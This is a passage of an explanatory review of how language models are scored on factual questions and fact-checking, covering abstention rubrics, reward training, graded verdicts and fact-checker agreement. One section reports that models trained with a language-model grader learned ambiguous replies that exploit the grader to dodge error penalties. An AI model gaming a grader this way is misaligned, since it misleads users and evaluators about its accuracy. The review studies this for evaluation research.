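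Under the closed rubric, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's because it answered almost every question, so accuracy under that rubric is a misleading measure of the models' knowledge. When both models answered almost everything, GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second is small enough that the two models probably have about the same amount of knowledge.

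GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it could not answer. The instruction to guess raised coverage by 61.7 points but correct answers by only 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the additional attempts were right, compared with 43.5% of the attempts it made under the closed rubric. This is an estimate, because the model produced new answers in the second run.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same effect among the larger models. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, while the accuracy of the other three changed by a point or less. Its gap behind GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4, so most of the gap came from its caution about guessing.

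Accuracy under an instruction to guess is a better measure of knowledge, but it includes lucky guesses and depends on the model following the instruction. The settings of a run can also affect it. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives figures for the same test from the company's GPT-5 system card, where "gpt-5-thinking-mini" had 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate, and o4-mini had 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate. The pattern is the same, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is six points more accurate than in the later experiment. If a model's accuracy can change by six points in a new run, a difference of two or four points between models means little.

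### Prompts that offer credit or ask for self-assessment

Like the open rubric, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt, but its prompt is more elaborate. It asks the model to state its confidence, gives the payoff for each outcome and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under those payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right.

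The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions that emphasises little-known subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they then asked it for its best guess. This step shows whether the model withheld answers that would have been wrong or simply answered less often.

The results for GPT-5 mini depend heavily on the prompt. The shares and average payoffs below follow from the published coverage and error figures:

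| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Accuracy | Error rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 45% | 52% | −0.05 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 23% | 6% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% | 0.34 |
| No answers at all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

The plain instruction to say "I don't know" cut errors the most, but it also suppressed many correct answers. With it, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong and 53% of those that would have been right, compared with 64% and 19% under I-CALM. Llama 3 8B, given the plain instruction, abstained on 99.8% of the questions. Zong and colleagues judge this amount of abstention impractical and present I-CALM as the better balance.

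By I-CALM's own payoffs, however, which value "I don't know" at 0.4 points, GPT-5 mini scored lower with I-CALM than with the plain instruction, and lower than it would have by never answering. Under I-CALM, it was right on 64.5% of the questions it attempted, below the 70% that the payoffs require. Like the four models in the Nature experiment, it moved in the right direction but was still too willing to answer. One can still prefer I-CALM because it gives users more correct answers, but that implies an abstention is worth less than 0.4 points to users.

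Announced payoffs had the largest effect of the three components. Asking for confidence helped prevent indiscriminate abstention, and the principles further concentrated abstentions on likely errors. The combination did not always beat the simpler method of withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence. When the researchers applied that method to GPT-5 mini at the same coverage, 32.3% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 35.5% under I-CALM. On average across the three models, though, I-CALM separated right from wrong answers better than the simpler method did.

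Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested chain-of-self-questioning, in which a model lists the information it would need, rates its confidence in each item and answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold. The main experiment used 11 models and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In the baseline, the same models reasoned step by step and then had to choose an option, so the method in effect added an "I don't know" option to a forced choice.

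At a threshold of 0.9, the average error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and selective accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. Both improvements held for every model. Coverage fell to 87.6%. Accuracy over all questions fell from 86.9% to about 79%, because about 69% of the abstentions replaced an answer that the step-by-step prompt had got right. The models lost about two correct answers for each error they avoided, so the method raises the average score only if the penalty for an error is about two points or more.

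That exchange was better than abstaining at random, in which case about 87% of the lost answers would have been correct. But when a model is right on most questions, even fairly well-chosen abstentions remove many correct answers.

Five of the models started with a much higher error rate on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The same method cut that rate from 41.2% to 27.4% while accuracy fell from 58.8% to about 56%, so the models avoided about four errors for each correct answer they lost.

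The threshold did not reliably indicate the probability of being right. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 changed coverage on TruthfulQA by less than one point because the confidence ratings were bunched together, so Şenol treats the threshold as a setting to tune and not as a probability. The method also requires three model calls per question instead of one.

Another reason to read the TruthfulQA scores cautiously is that eight of the 11 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% under a direct prompt. Models that differ so much in size and age are unlikely to know almost exactly the same amount. Something about the test or the way it was run may have capped their scores, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

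### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can prompt a finished model to behave differently, or they can change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, the theory predicts that training will eliminate "I don't know".

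Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, ran this test with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on Natural Questions. They compared the right-or-wrong reward with a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The three-way reward comes from TruthRL, a training method that Zhepei Wei and colleagues published in 2025. KARL is the method that Gao and colleagues propose as an improvement. The net scores here follow from their published shares:

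| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0% |
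| Qwen, three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both models. This is the most direct evidence that such scoring produces guessing, because the model and the training questions stayed the same while the reward changed. Qwen's error rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, but Llama's fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Llama had rarely abstained to begin with, and training also made it more accurate.

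Llama's error rate was 32.2 percentage points lower with the three-way reward than with the right-or-wrong reward, but its rate of correct answers was also 21.4 points lower. The three-way reward also made Llama's answers more cautious on subjects outside the training questions. On BioASQ, a biomedical test, it reduced errors from 43.9% to 4.0% compared with the prompt alone, but accuracy fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

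Gao and colleagues attribute the excess caution to how the training program compares answers. It samples eight replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If six replies are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so each abstention scores 0.75 above it and each error 0.25 below. Early in training, groups containing only errors and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that influence abstention, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to give more correct answers.

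A smaller penalty would not have solved this. The program divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. In a group that contains only errors and abstentions, this step cancels out the size of the penalty, so L = 1 and L = 9 push the model equally hard towards abstaining. In some runs, the model came to abstain on every question. All eight replies then earned the same reward, so the program had nothing to reinforce.

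KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer. If at least one of the eight replies is correct, an abstention is penalized as much as an error. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 point. The first stage of training uses the right-or-wrong reward for half of the questions, so that the model explores answers before it learns when to withhold them.

The rule counts a question as one the model can answer if the model gets it right once in eight attempts, although a penalty of L = 1 favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. This helps to explain why KARL makes more errors than the three-way reward. It also means that the claim of a better trade-off depends on how the results are scored. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that combines the three shares and puts KARL ahead of the three-way reward for both models, by 51.3 to 26.0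 for Qwen. On the net score, the three-way reward is ahead for Qwen. For Llama, KARL is ahead at L = 1 but falls behind once the penalty for an error exceeds about 1.5 points.

Abstention was also hard to restore after training had removed it. When the researchers used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, even though abstentions then earned credit. Training can reinforce only replies that the model produces, so it had no abstentions to reinforce. Easy training questions caused a similar problem. When Llama trained on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

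### How a grader can reward ambiguity

Training with three outcomes requires a grader to classify each reply as correct, uncertain or wrong. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model alone did this grading, the trained model began to give ambiguous replies. The grader could mark such a reply correct if it contained the right answer and uncertain if it did not, so the trained model avoided the penalty for an error either way.

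Training would favour ambiguous replies because they earn the most on average. Suppose a model has a probability p of naming the right answer. Under the three-way reward, a plain answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages 2p − 1, and an abstention earns 0. An ambiguous reply earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which averages p, so it earns more than either alternative whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0.3, for example, a plain answer loses 0.4 points on average, while an ambiguous one gains 0.3.

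This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because the program reinforces the wording that the grader scores most favourably. Gao and colleagues do not say how common the ambiguous replies became, so their finding shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

They removed the loophole by searching each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" before the grader saw it. Any reply with such a phrase counted as an abstention, so an ambiguous reply containing one could get no more than the score for an abstention. The grader decided only whether the remaining replies were correct.

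The new rule can count a reply as an abstention even when it makes a prediction. For example, the model with the three-way reward said in one reply that a population of chickens would probably increase but that it didn't know the exact outcome. The grade doesn't show whether a user would find that reply helpful or misleading.

A benchmark with a well-chosen penalty for wrong answers can still reward bluffing if its grader misses the errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

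### Does scoring cause hallucination?

The Nature paper's claim is narrower than its title may suggest. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument is that false answers first arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and that scoring then gives developers too little reason to remove them.

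Kalai and colleagues support the first part with a proof. They compare producing a true statement with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, since one can label a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here, V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is also small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state many false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

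For facts that follow no pattern, the proof gives a more concrete estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, which is consistent with models rarely getting them wrong. The result applies before developers train the model further to be helpful and honest, and it does not show that finished models have to make things up. OpenAI likewise says in its announcement that a model can avoid the error by abstaining.

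The second part of the argument is harder to establish. The KARL experiments show that training a model with a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention, but public benchmarks usually influence a model less directly, through its developers' choices. The survey of ten benchmarks shows that most give developers a reason to favour guessing, but it does not show how many of today's false answers result from that incentive. Measuring this would require comparable models that developers had selected under different scoring rules.

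OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. The incentive to guess therefore does not always prevent caution, though it may still discourage it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy scores treat abstentions and wrong answers the same, so the developers had to accept a lower accuracy score to follow their own policy.

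Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the main benchmarks rather than adding more tests for hallucination. They say such tests already exist but have not solved the problem, because scores on the main benchmarks outweigh them.

That reply is reasonable, but the announcement is too optimistic in calling new scoring a "straightforward fix". The negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 show that getting a model to respond well is harder than changing the points on a benchmark. Gao and colleagues accept that ordinary training encourages guessing, but they criticise fixed three-way rewards for making models too cautious. Their results support that criticism, since Qwen lost about half of its correct answers under a reward that ranked the outcomes in the right order.

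A model that adjusts its caution on request may still guess in ordinary use, when nobody states a penalty. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differed greatly under the closed rubric but hardly at all when told to guess. The closed-rubric result better indicates what a user would see, while the open-rubric result is a better measure of what the models know.

Three of the four authors of the Nature paper worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how its products' errors are explained and measured. The results don't obviously favour the company, since Google's model had the highest score in every column of the comparison, and the authors have released their code. Independent groups have also found that rewards and instructions change how often models abstain. But the authors place much of the responsibility on benchmarks that the whole industry uses, so their affiliation is relevant when judging how much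 the companies could have done without waiting for those benchmarks to change.

Nearly all of these experiments use short questions with one accepted answer. A longer reply may contain ten correct statements, one false one and a warning about another, so it does not clearly fit any of the three categories. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is less suited to long or open-ended answers, which would need finer scoring. The measured trade-off between errors and coverage therefore applies to questions such as a person's birthday and may not hold for a page of medical advice.

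## Graded verdicts: model accuracy and human agreement

Political claims, like long answers, often mix truth and falsehood, so many fact-checkers rate such claims on a scale. A scale with more steps can record more about a claim, but it also gives an AI system more ways to be wrong. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on the same claims using scales of five, three and two steps.

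The researchers used 17,856 claims by public figures that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and January 2024. PolitiFact's Pants on Fire rating is for false claims that are also ridiculous, so they counted it as False, which left five ratings. For the three-step scale, they merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False. For the two-step scale, they also counted Half True as true.

The four models came from Meta's Llama 3 series and had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each had to analyse the claim, choose a verdict and explain it. In one set of runs the models saw only the claim, its speaker and its context, and in another they also saw up to ten web search results. The researchers removed fact-checking sites and any result with words such as "debunk", so that a model could not simply copy PolitiFact's verdict. Llama 3.3 70B did best:

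| Scale | Accuracy, claim only | Accuracy, with search results | Always giving the commonest verdict | Model's lead, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 35.7% | 40.5% | 29.3% | 11.2 points |
| Three steps | 55.6% | 58.9% | 47.3% | 11.6 points |
| Two steps | 70.7% | 73.4% | 52.7% | 20.7 points |

When the verdict scale is reduced from five steps to three, the model's accuracy rises by 18.4 points, but the accuracy of a program that gives every claim the most common verdict rises by 18.0 points. The model's lead over that program is therefore almost the same on the five-step and three-step scales, and it grows only on the two-step scale.

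Sahitaj and colleagues used an easier baseline, a program that guesses each verdict at random in proportion to how common it is. It would score 21.3% on the five-step scale and 37.1% on the three-step scale. The smallest Llama model, given only the claims, scored 27.3% and 46.4%, but a program that always answered "false" would have scored higher on both scales.

Merging labels raises accuracy partly because it leaves fewer ways to be wrong. An answer that matches the correct rating on a five-step scale still matches it after a merger, so merging the labels on a fixed set of answers can never lower the score. In this experiment, the models answered separately on each scale, but a match was still more likely with fewer labels. Another model graded their explanations, and the researchers found no significant difference in quality between the scales.

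The two-step results are less certain than the others. The paper gives both accuracy and a micro-averaged F-score, which should be identical when every claim gets exactly one label. They are identical on five and three steps, but on two steps the best model has an accuracy of 73.4% and an F-score of 74.7%, and the smallest has 50.4% and 62.4%. The paper does not explain the gap.

### Correcting for chance

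A chance correction measures how much of the distance between a baseline and a perfect score a system has covered:

corrected score = (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

With a baseline that always gives the most common verdict, Llama 3.3 70B has a corrected score of 16% on five steps, 22% on three and 44% on two. The task therefore got easier for the model with fewer steps, even after allowing for the easier baseline.

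The corrected score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals. The researchers asked whether each hypothesis was true or false ten times, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the published finding. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time. Since a coin toss would be right half the time, they calculated a corrected score of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60 and gave the model a D.

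A coin toss is a poor baseline here because most of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4% of those that the original studies had not supported. Let s be the share that the studies did support. Even if the model got every one of those right, its accuracy of 80% requires

s + 0.164(1 − s) ≥ 0.80,

which gives s ≥ 0.76. A program that always answered "true" would therefore score at least 76%, and with that program as the baseline, the model's corrected score is 16% at most.

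Cicek and colleagues call their 60% figure Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. Kappa has the same form as the corrected score, but its baseline is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. GPT-5 mini answered "true" to most questions and most hypotheses were true, which put chance agreement far above 50%. Given the published figures, kappa is at most about 0.23.

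The corrected figure also led to confused news coverage. HealthDay (2026) told readers that ChatGPT "scored 60%" in judging scientific and medical claims, when it had answered 80% of the questions correctly and the hypotheses came from business research. Both figures, however, overstate how well the model recognized unsupported hypotheses, since it accepted about five out of six of them.

Some of those answers may not be errors. A study that finds no significant effect has not shown that the effect doesn't exist, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported hypothesis is not necessarily false. "Not shown" would often be the better verdict, but the test allowed only "true" or "false".

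### Where "half true" goes

Anyone who turns a graded scale into a true/false test has to decide what to do with the middle. In the data that Sahitaj and colleagues collected, 3,534 claims are Half True, about a fifth of the total. Their published counts allow a comparison of three ways to treat those claims:

| Half True claims | Share true | Share false | Score for always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
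| Count as true | 52.7% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Leave out | 41.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Count as false | 32.9% | 67.1% | 67.1% |

The same one-word program gains almost 20 points if the designer moves Half True from one side to the other.

Sahitaj and colleagues counted these claims as true, saying they wanted to follow PolitiFact's definitions. But the definition of Half True mentions missing details as well as partial accuracy, so a designer who cares mostly about misleading claims could use it to justify counting them as false. The mayoral candidate's claim that burglaries had doubled, from two to four, would then change from true to false without any new evidence.

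In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) collected 60,000 claims from several fact-checking organisations. They counted any mixture of true and false content as false, along with claims rated "unproven" or "legend". Under these rules, 90% of the claims counted as false, partly because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look doubtful.

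Fontana and colleagues drew 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023. To test models on events after their training data ended, they also drew 500 claims from 2024, but could find only 30 true ones. A program that always answered "false" would be 50% accurate on the older claims and 94% accurate on the new ones, so plain accuracy could make a model that tends to answer "false" look better on news it had never seen.

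Counting "unproven" as false also hides the difference between refuted and unconfirmed claims, as the merged labels in *TRUE* did. Fontana and colleagues had the models score each claim from 0 to 100 because asking for a label had produced inconsistent results in their trials. An evaluator must then choose the score at which a claim counts as true, and that choice can also change the result.

### Near misses and reversals

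Exact-match accuracy counts a verdict that is close to the right one as simply wrong. Suppose PolitiFact has rated ten claims False. One model calls all ten Mostly False, while another calls three False and seven True. The first model's accuracy is 0% and the second's is 30%, although most people would rather rely on the first.

Ordinal measures account for the order of the labels. An evaluator can number the ratings from 1 for False to 5 for True, square the difference between the model's rating and the correct one, and average the results. In the example, the model that always says Mostly False has a mean squared error of 1. The other model's error is 11.2, because each of its seven reversals is off by four steps and adds 16 to the total.

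In *FACT5*, Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025) used this measure on 150 statements that PolitiFact, Snopes, the Washington Post and CNN had checked between January 2024 and January 2025. They converted the organisations' different ratings to one five-step scale and also let the models answer "unverifiable". In the simpler of two conditions, a model saw only the statement. In the other, it split the statement into separate claims, wrote questions about each one, searched the web for answers, rated each claim and then rated the whole statement.

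| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Statement only | With all the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy across the ratings | 21% | 25% |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Statements with a verdict, out of 150 | 89 | 101 |

Weighted kappa compares the squared distances between the model's ratings and the correct ones with those expected if the model's ratings were shuffled at random among the statements. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The extra steps raised Gemini's weighted kappa a great deal but hardly changed its exact accuracy, probably because its ratings moved closer to the correct ones without often reaching them.

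However, the measures cover different sets of statements. Chowdhury and colleagues counted "unverifiable" answers in the accuracy figure but left them out of the squared error and the weighted kappa, reasoning that such answers have no position on the scale. Gemini's 49 non-verdicts in the longer procedure therefore lowered its accuracy but had no direct effect on its kappa, which covers only the 101 statements Gemini rated.

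Squared error also favours a program that chooses middle ratings. Always answering Half True on these 150 statements gives a mean squared error of 2.2, slightly better than the 2.3 that Gemini achieved from the statement alone. Weighted kappa does not reward this strategy, because a program that gives every statement the same rating scores exactly 0. Another weakness of both measures is that they treat the step from False to Mostly False as equal to the step from Half True to Mostly True, which is only a convenient assumption.

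Chowdhury and colleagues also ran each test three times and kept the rating nearest to the correct one, which reduced Gemini's squared error to 0.8. This method requires already knowing the correct rating, but the result shows that a good answer was often among the three, which might help a human editor who reviews several suggestions.

The errors in those best-of-three results show why merging the grades into true and false can change which model looks better. Gemini's most common mistake was rating Half True statements Mostly True, which happened 14 times. Mistral 7B, a small open model, most often erred by rating False statements Mostly False, which happened 20 times. After merging, Mistral's 20 mistakes disappear whether Half True counts as true or false, while Gemini's 14 disappear only if it counts as true.

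Mistral correctly rated 63% of the Mostly True statements but only 22% of the Half True ones and 22% of the True ones. It rated 40% of the Half True statements Mostly True and 33% Mostly False, and it rated 44% of the True statements Mostly True. Each of these categories had only 27 statements, so a few different answers would change the percentages noticeably. The paper's kappa figures for Mistral are unusable because the text and a table give different values for the same runs.

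### Small changes in wording

A model's rating can also change with the wording of the request. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 wordings of the same request, half formal and half conversational, and used them to have GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B rate 1,200 PolitiFact claims, 200 for each of the six ratings.

Liu measured closeness, which is 1 for a correct rating and 0 for the largest possible error. GPT-4o mini's average closeness stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 across prompts, and Liu concluded that fact-checking is fairly resistant to changes in prompt wording. But when GPT-4o mini sorted questions by type, its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across another 20 equivalent prompts.

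The conclusion looks weaker when one counts exact matches. Any two prompts produced the same rating on only 46% to 71% of the claims, and accuracy was about 30%. The average stayed stable while many individual ratings changed. A change in rating on at least 29% of the claims doesn't fit well with Liu's description of the models as stubbornly repeating the same wrong answers.

A closeness of 0.76 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered Half True would score 0.70 on these claims if the six ratings are equally spaced. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.709, which is only slightly higher. Its accuracy of around 30% is clearly better than the 17% that a constant answer would get, so the model beats a constant answer more convincingly on accuracy, even though accuracy is the harsher measure.

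Errors can't be scored by their distance from the correct label when the labels have no order. SciHal, a 2025 competition on detecting errors in the answers of an AI research assistant, had one task with three labels: the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Another task had eight, including "numeric error", "entity error" and "missing information". A numeric error is no closer to an entity error than to missing information, so all wrong labels count equally.

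In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) came first of nine teams on a three-label task and second on an eight-label task, with weighted F-scores of 0.60 and 0.50. A weighted F-score combines, for each label, how often the model is right when it uses the label and how many of the label's cases it finds. The team combined three models for the three-label task and used one for the eight-label task. That one model had scored 0.57 on the three-label task, so its score fell by 0.07 with eight labels, though the two scores come from different test sets.

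Adding five labels lowered scores surprisingly little, probably because the three-label task was already difficult, as SciHal's test sets contained only claims on which a human expert and a language model had at first disagreed. Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims with different labels. When a claim contained a detail missing from the source, annotators sometimes chose "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", with almost the same justification.

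This inconsistency lowered the scores of models that followed the written definitions. GPT-4o, prompted with those definitions, scored 0.43 on three labels. Much smaller models trained on the competition's own data did better, and Schopf and colleagues think these models had learned the annotators' habits. If so, part of a high score on such a test reflects skill at predicting annotators, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true.

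### A set of verdicts instead of one

A model that is uncertain between ratings could give several, and conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing how many. The researcher runs the model on claims with known ratings and records the probability it gives to each claim's correct rating. Suppose there are 999 such claims and the aim is to include the correct rating 90% of the time. The researcher finds the highest cut-off that 900 of those probabilities reach, say 7%. For a new claim, the model then gives every rating to which it assigns a probability of at least 7%.

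If the model assigns a new claim probabilities of 4% for Pants on Fire, 30% for False, 25% for Mostly False, 20% for Half True, 15% for Mostly True and 6% for True, the set contains the four ratings from False to Mostly True. A more confident model might produce a set with only one or two ratings.

With this method, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct rating on average, however poor the model, as long as the new claims resemble the earlier ones. A weak model reaches 90% by producing large sets, so the size of the sets shows how far the model can narrow down the rating. A set with all six ratings is equivalent to "I don't know".

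In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Nechita (2026) applied the method to more than 10,000 PolitiFact claims with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Without the fact-check article, the sets typically contained both true and false ratings, so at the 90% level these small models could not reliably tell true claims from false ones.

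When the models could read PolitiFact's article on the claim, the sets became much smaller, and Nechita considers them small enough to help a human fact-checker. The practical benefit is less obvious, since a fact-checker who already has the article has little need to predict its verdict. Still, the result suggests that the models struggled mainly because they lacked evidence, and less because of the six-step scale.

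The 90% guarantee holds only on average over all claims, so the sets could contain the correct rating more often for False claims than for Half True ones. It also covers only whether the set contains PolitiFact's rating, and another organisation might have rated the claim differently.

### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

All of these tests treat a human verdict as the correct answer, but some political scientists have questioned whether fact-checkers' verdicts deserve that status. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers' methods fall short of the standards of social science. They objected, for instance, that fact-checkers give a single rating to a statement that contains several facts, and rate claims about the future. In their view, political facts are often open to interpretation, and a rating hides this.

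Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had too little evidence for such a sweeping conclusion. She also pointed to consistency between fact-checkers who had examined the same claims. Consistency can't settle the whole dispute, because two organisations can make the same mistake or share a questionable method. But if they often disagree, at least one of them must be a poor reference for grading answers.

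Later studies measured the disagreement. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had checked only one in ten statements. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for the statements both had rated. Lim considered this much too low for social science. If chance would produce 25% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 would mean the two organisations gave the same rating to 64% of the statements.

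In the published version, Lim reports that the two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less in the middle of the scale.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found much closer agreement between fact-checkers. They collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and identified 749 claims that both had checked. After they adjusted for minor differences in the ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

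The two studies' results differ partly because they define agreement differently. Lim's kappa counts differences of degree, while Lee and colleagues looked for contradictions. If one organisation rates a claim False and the other rates it Mostly False, they haven't contradicted each other, but a model that copied one of them perfectly would lose a point on that claim in an exact-match test based on the other.

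The claims also differed. Lee and colleagues studied claims that fact-checkers had debunked, many of which were probably clear falsehoods. Agreement is easy to reach on such claims. If two organisations each randomly rate 90% of claims false and 10% true, they will still agree 82% of the time. Unlike a count of conflicting verdicts, kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Comparing organisations' verdicts also requires matching their scales. The Washington Post awards one to four Pinocchios, which have no exact equivalents among PolitiFact's six ratings. Crowley (2023), PolitiFact's copy chief, wrote an article about fact-checking, and a reader commented to dispute the statement that 521 claims had "received identical ratings", because Snopes and PolitiFact use different scales. The number appears to come from the study by Lee and colleagues. If so, about 70% of the 749 pairs matched before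 any adjustment for small differences.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared which false and misleading statements by Donald Trump the Washington Post and PolitiFact chose to check, and how deceptive each organisation judged them to be. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was basically true or false, but only moderately on the degree. This fits both earlier studies, and it means that a true/false test has a much more reliable answer key than a five-step one.

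Fact-checkers can disagree more about broad political questions. Marietta and colleagues (2015) compared three fact-checkers and found that they agreed on the existence of climate change but not on the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

Not all fact-checkers regard the ratings as measurements. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, described assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and noted that editors' judgement may shift over time. This is a problem for datasets that cover nearly two decades of ratings. A claim from 2008 and a similar one from 2024 could have different labels because the editors changed, and a model would lose a point for treating them alike.

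### Errors in the answer key

Reducing the scale to two labels does not remove all disagreement. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks in which a system reads a document and labels a statement as either supported or unsupported by it. The researchers had already removed about 42% of the original examples because a language model judged the statements too vague to verify, so the remaining ones should have been fairly clear.

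To avoid rereading every example, the researchers had four language models answer each one and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Other models then graded the reasoning behind the disagreement. Five of the researchers reviewed the 344 examples that passed this check, with at least two people reading each one. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the full set), 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%) and the models had made a mistake in the remaining 68.

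In one ambiguous example, a football report mentions "United" and the statement refers to the "Red Devils". Readers will say that the document supports the statement only if they know that both are names for Manchester United. In other examples, readers had to decide whether 1,000 is an acceptable way to write 1000.3, or whether a surname might belong to someone else. The two researchers' first answers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples they inspected.

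Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and compared the models' scores before and after. The scores are F-scores averaged over the two labels:

| Model | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
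| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second and went from 0.7 points behind MiniCheck to 4.2 points ahead. The order of the models in third, fourth and fifth place matters less, because they are within two points of one another after the cleaning.

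On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored 9.4, while a coin toss would score about 50. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers found the examples. They searched for cases where a strong language model gave a well-argued answer that differed from the human label, so other strong models were likely to differ from the label too. The low score therefore doesn't show that o1 is bad at ambiguous cases.

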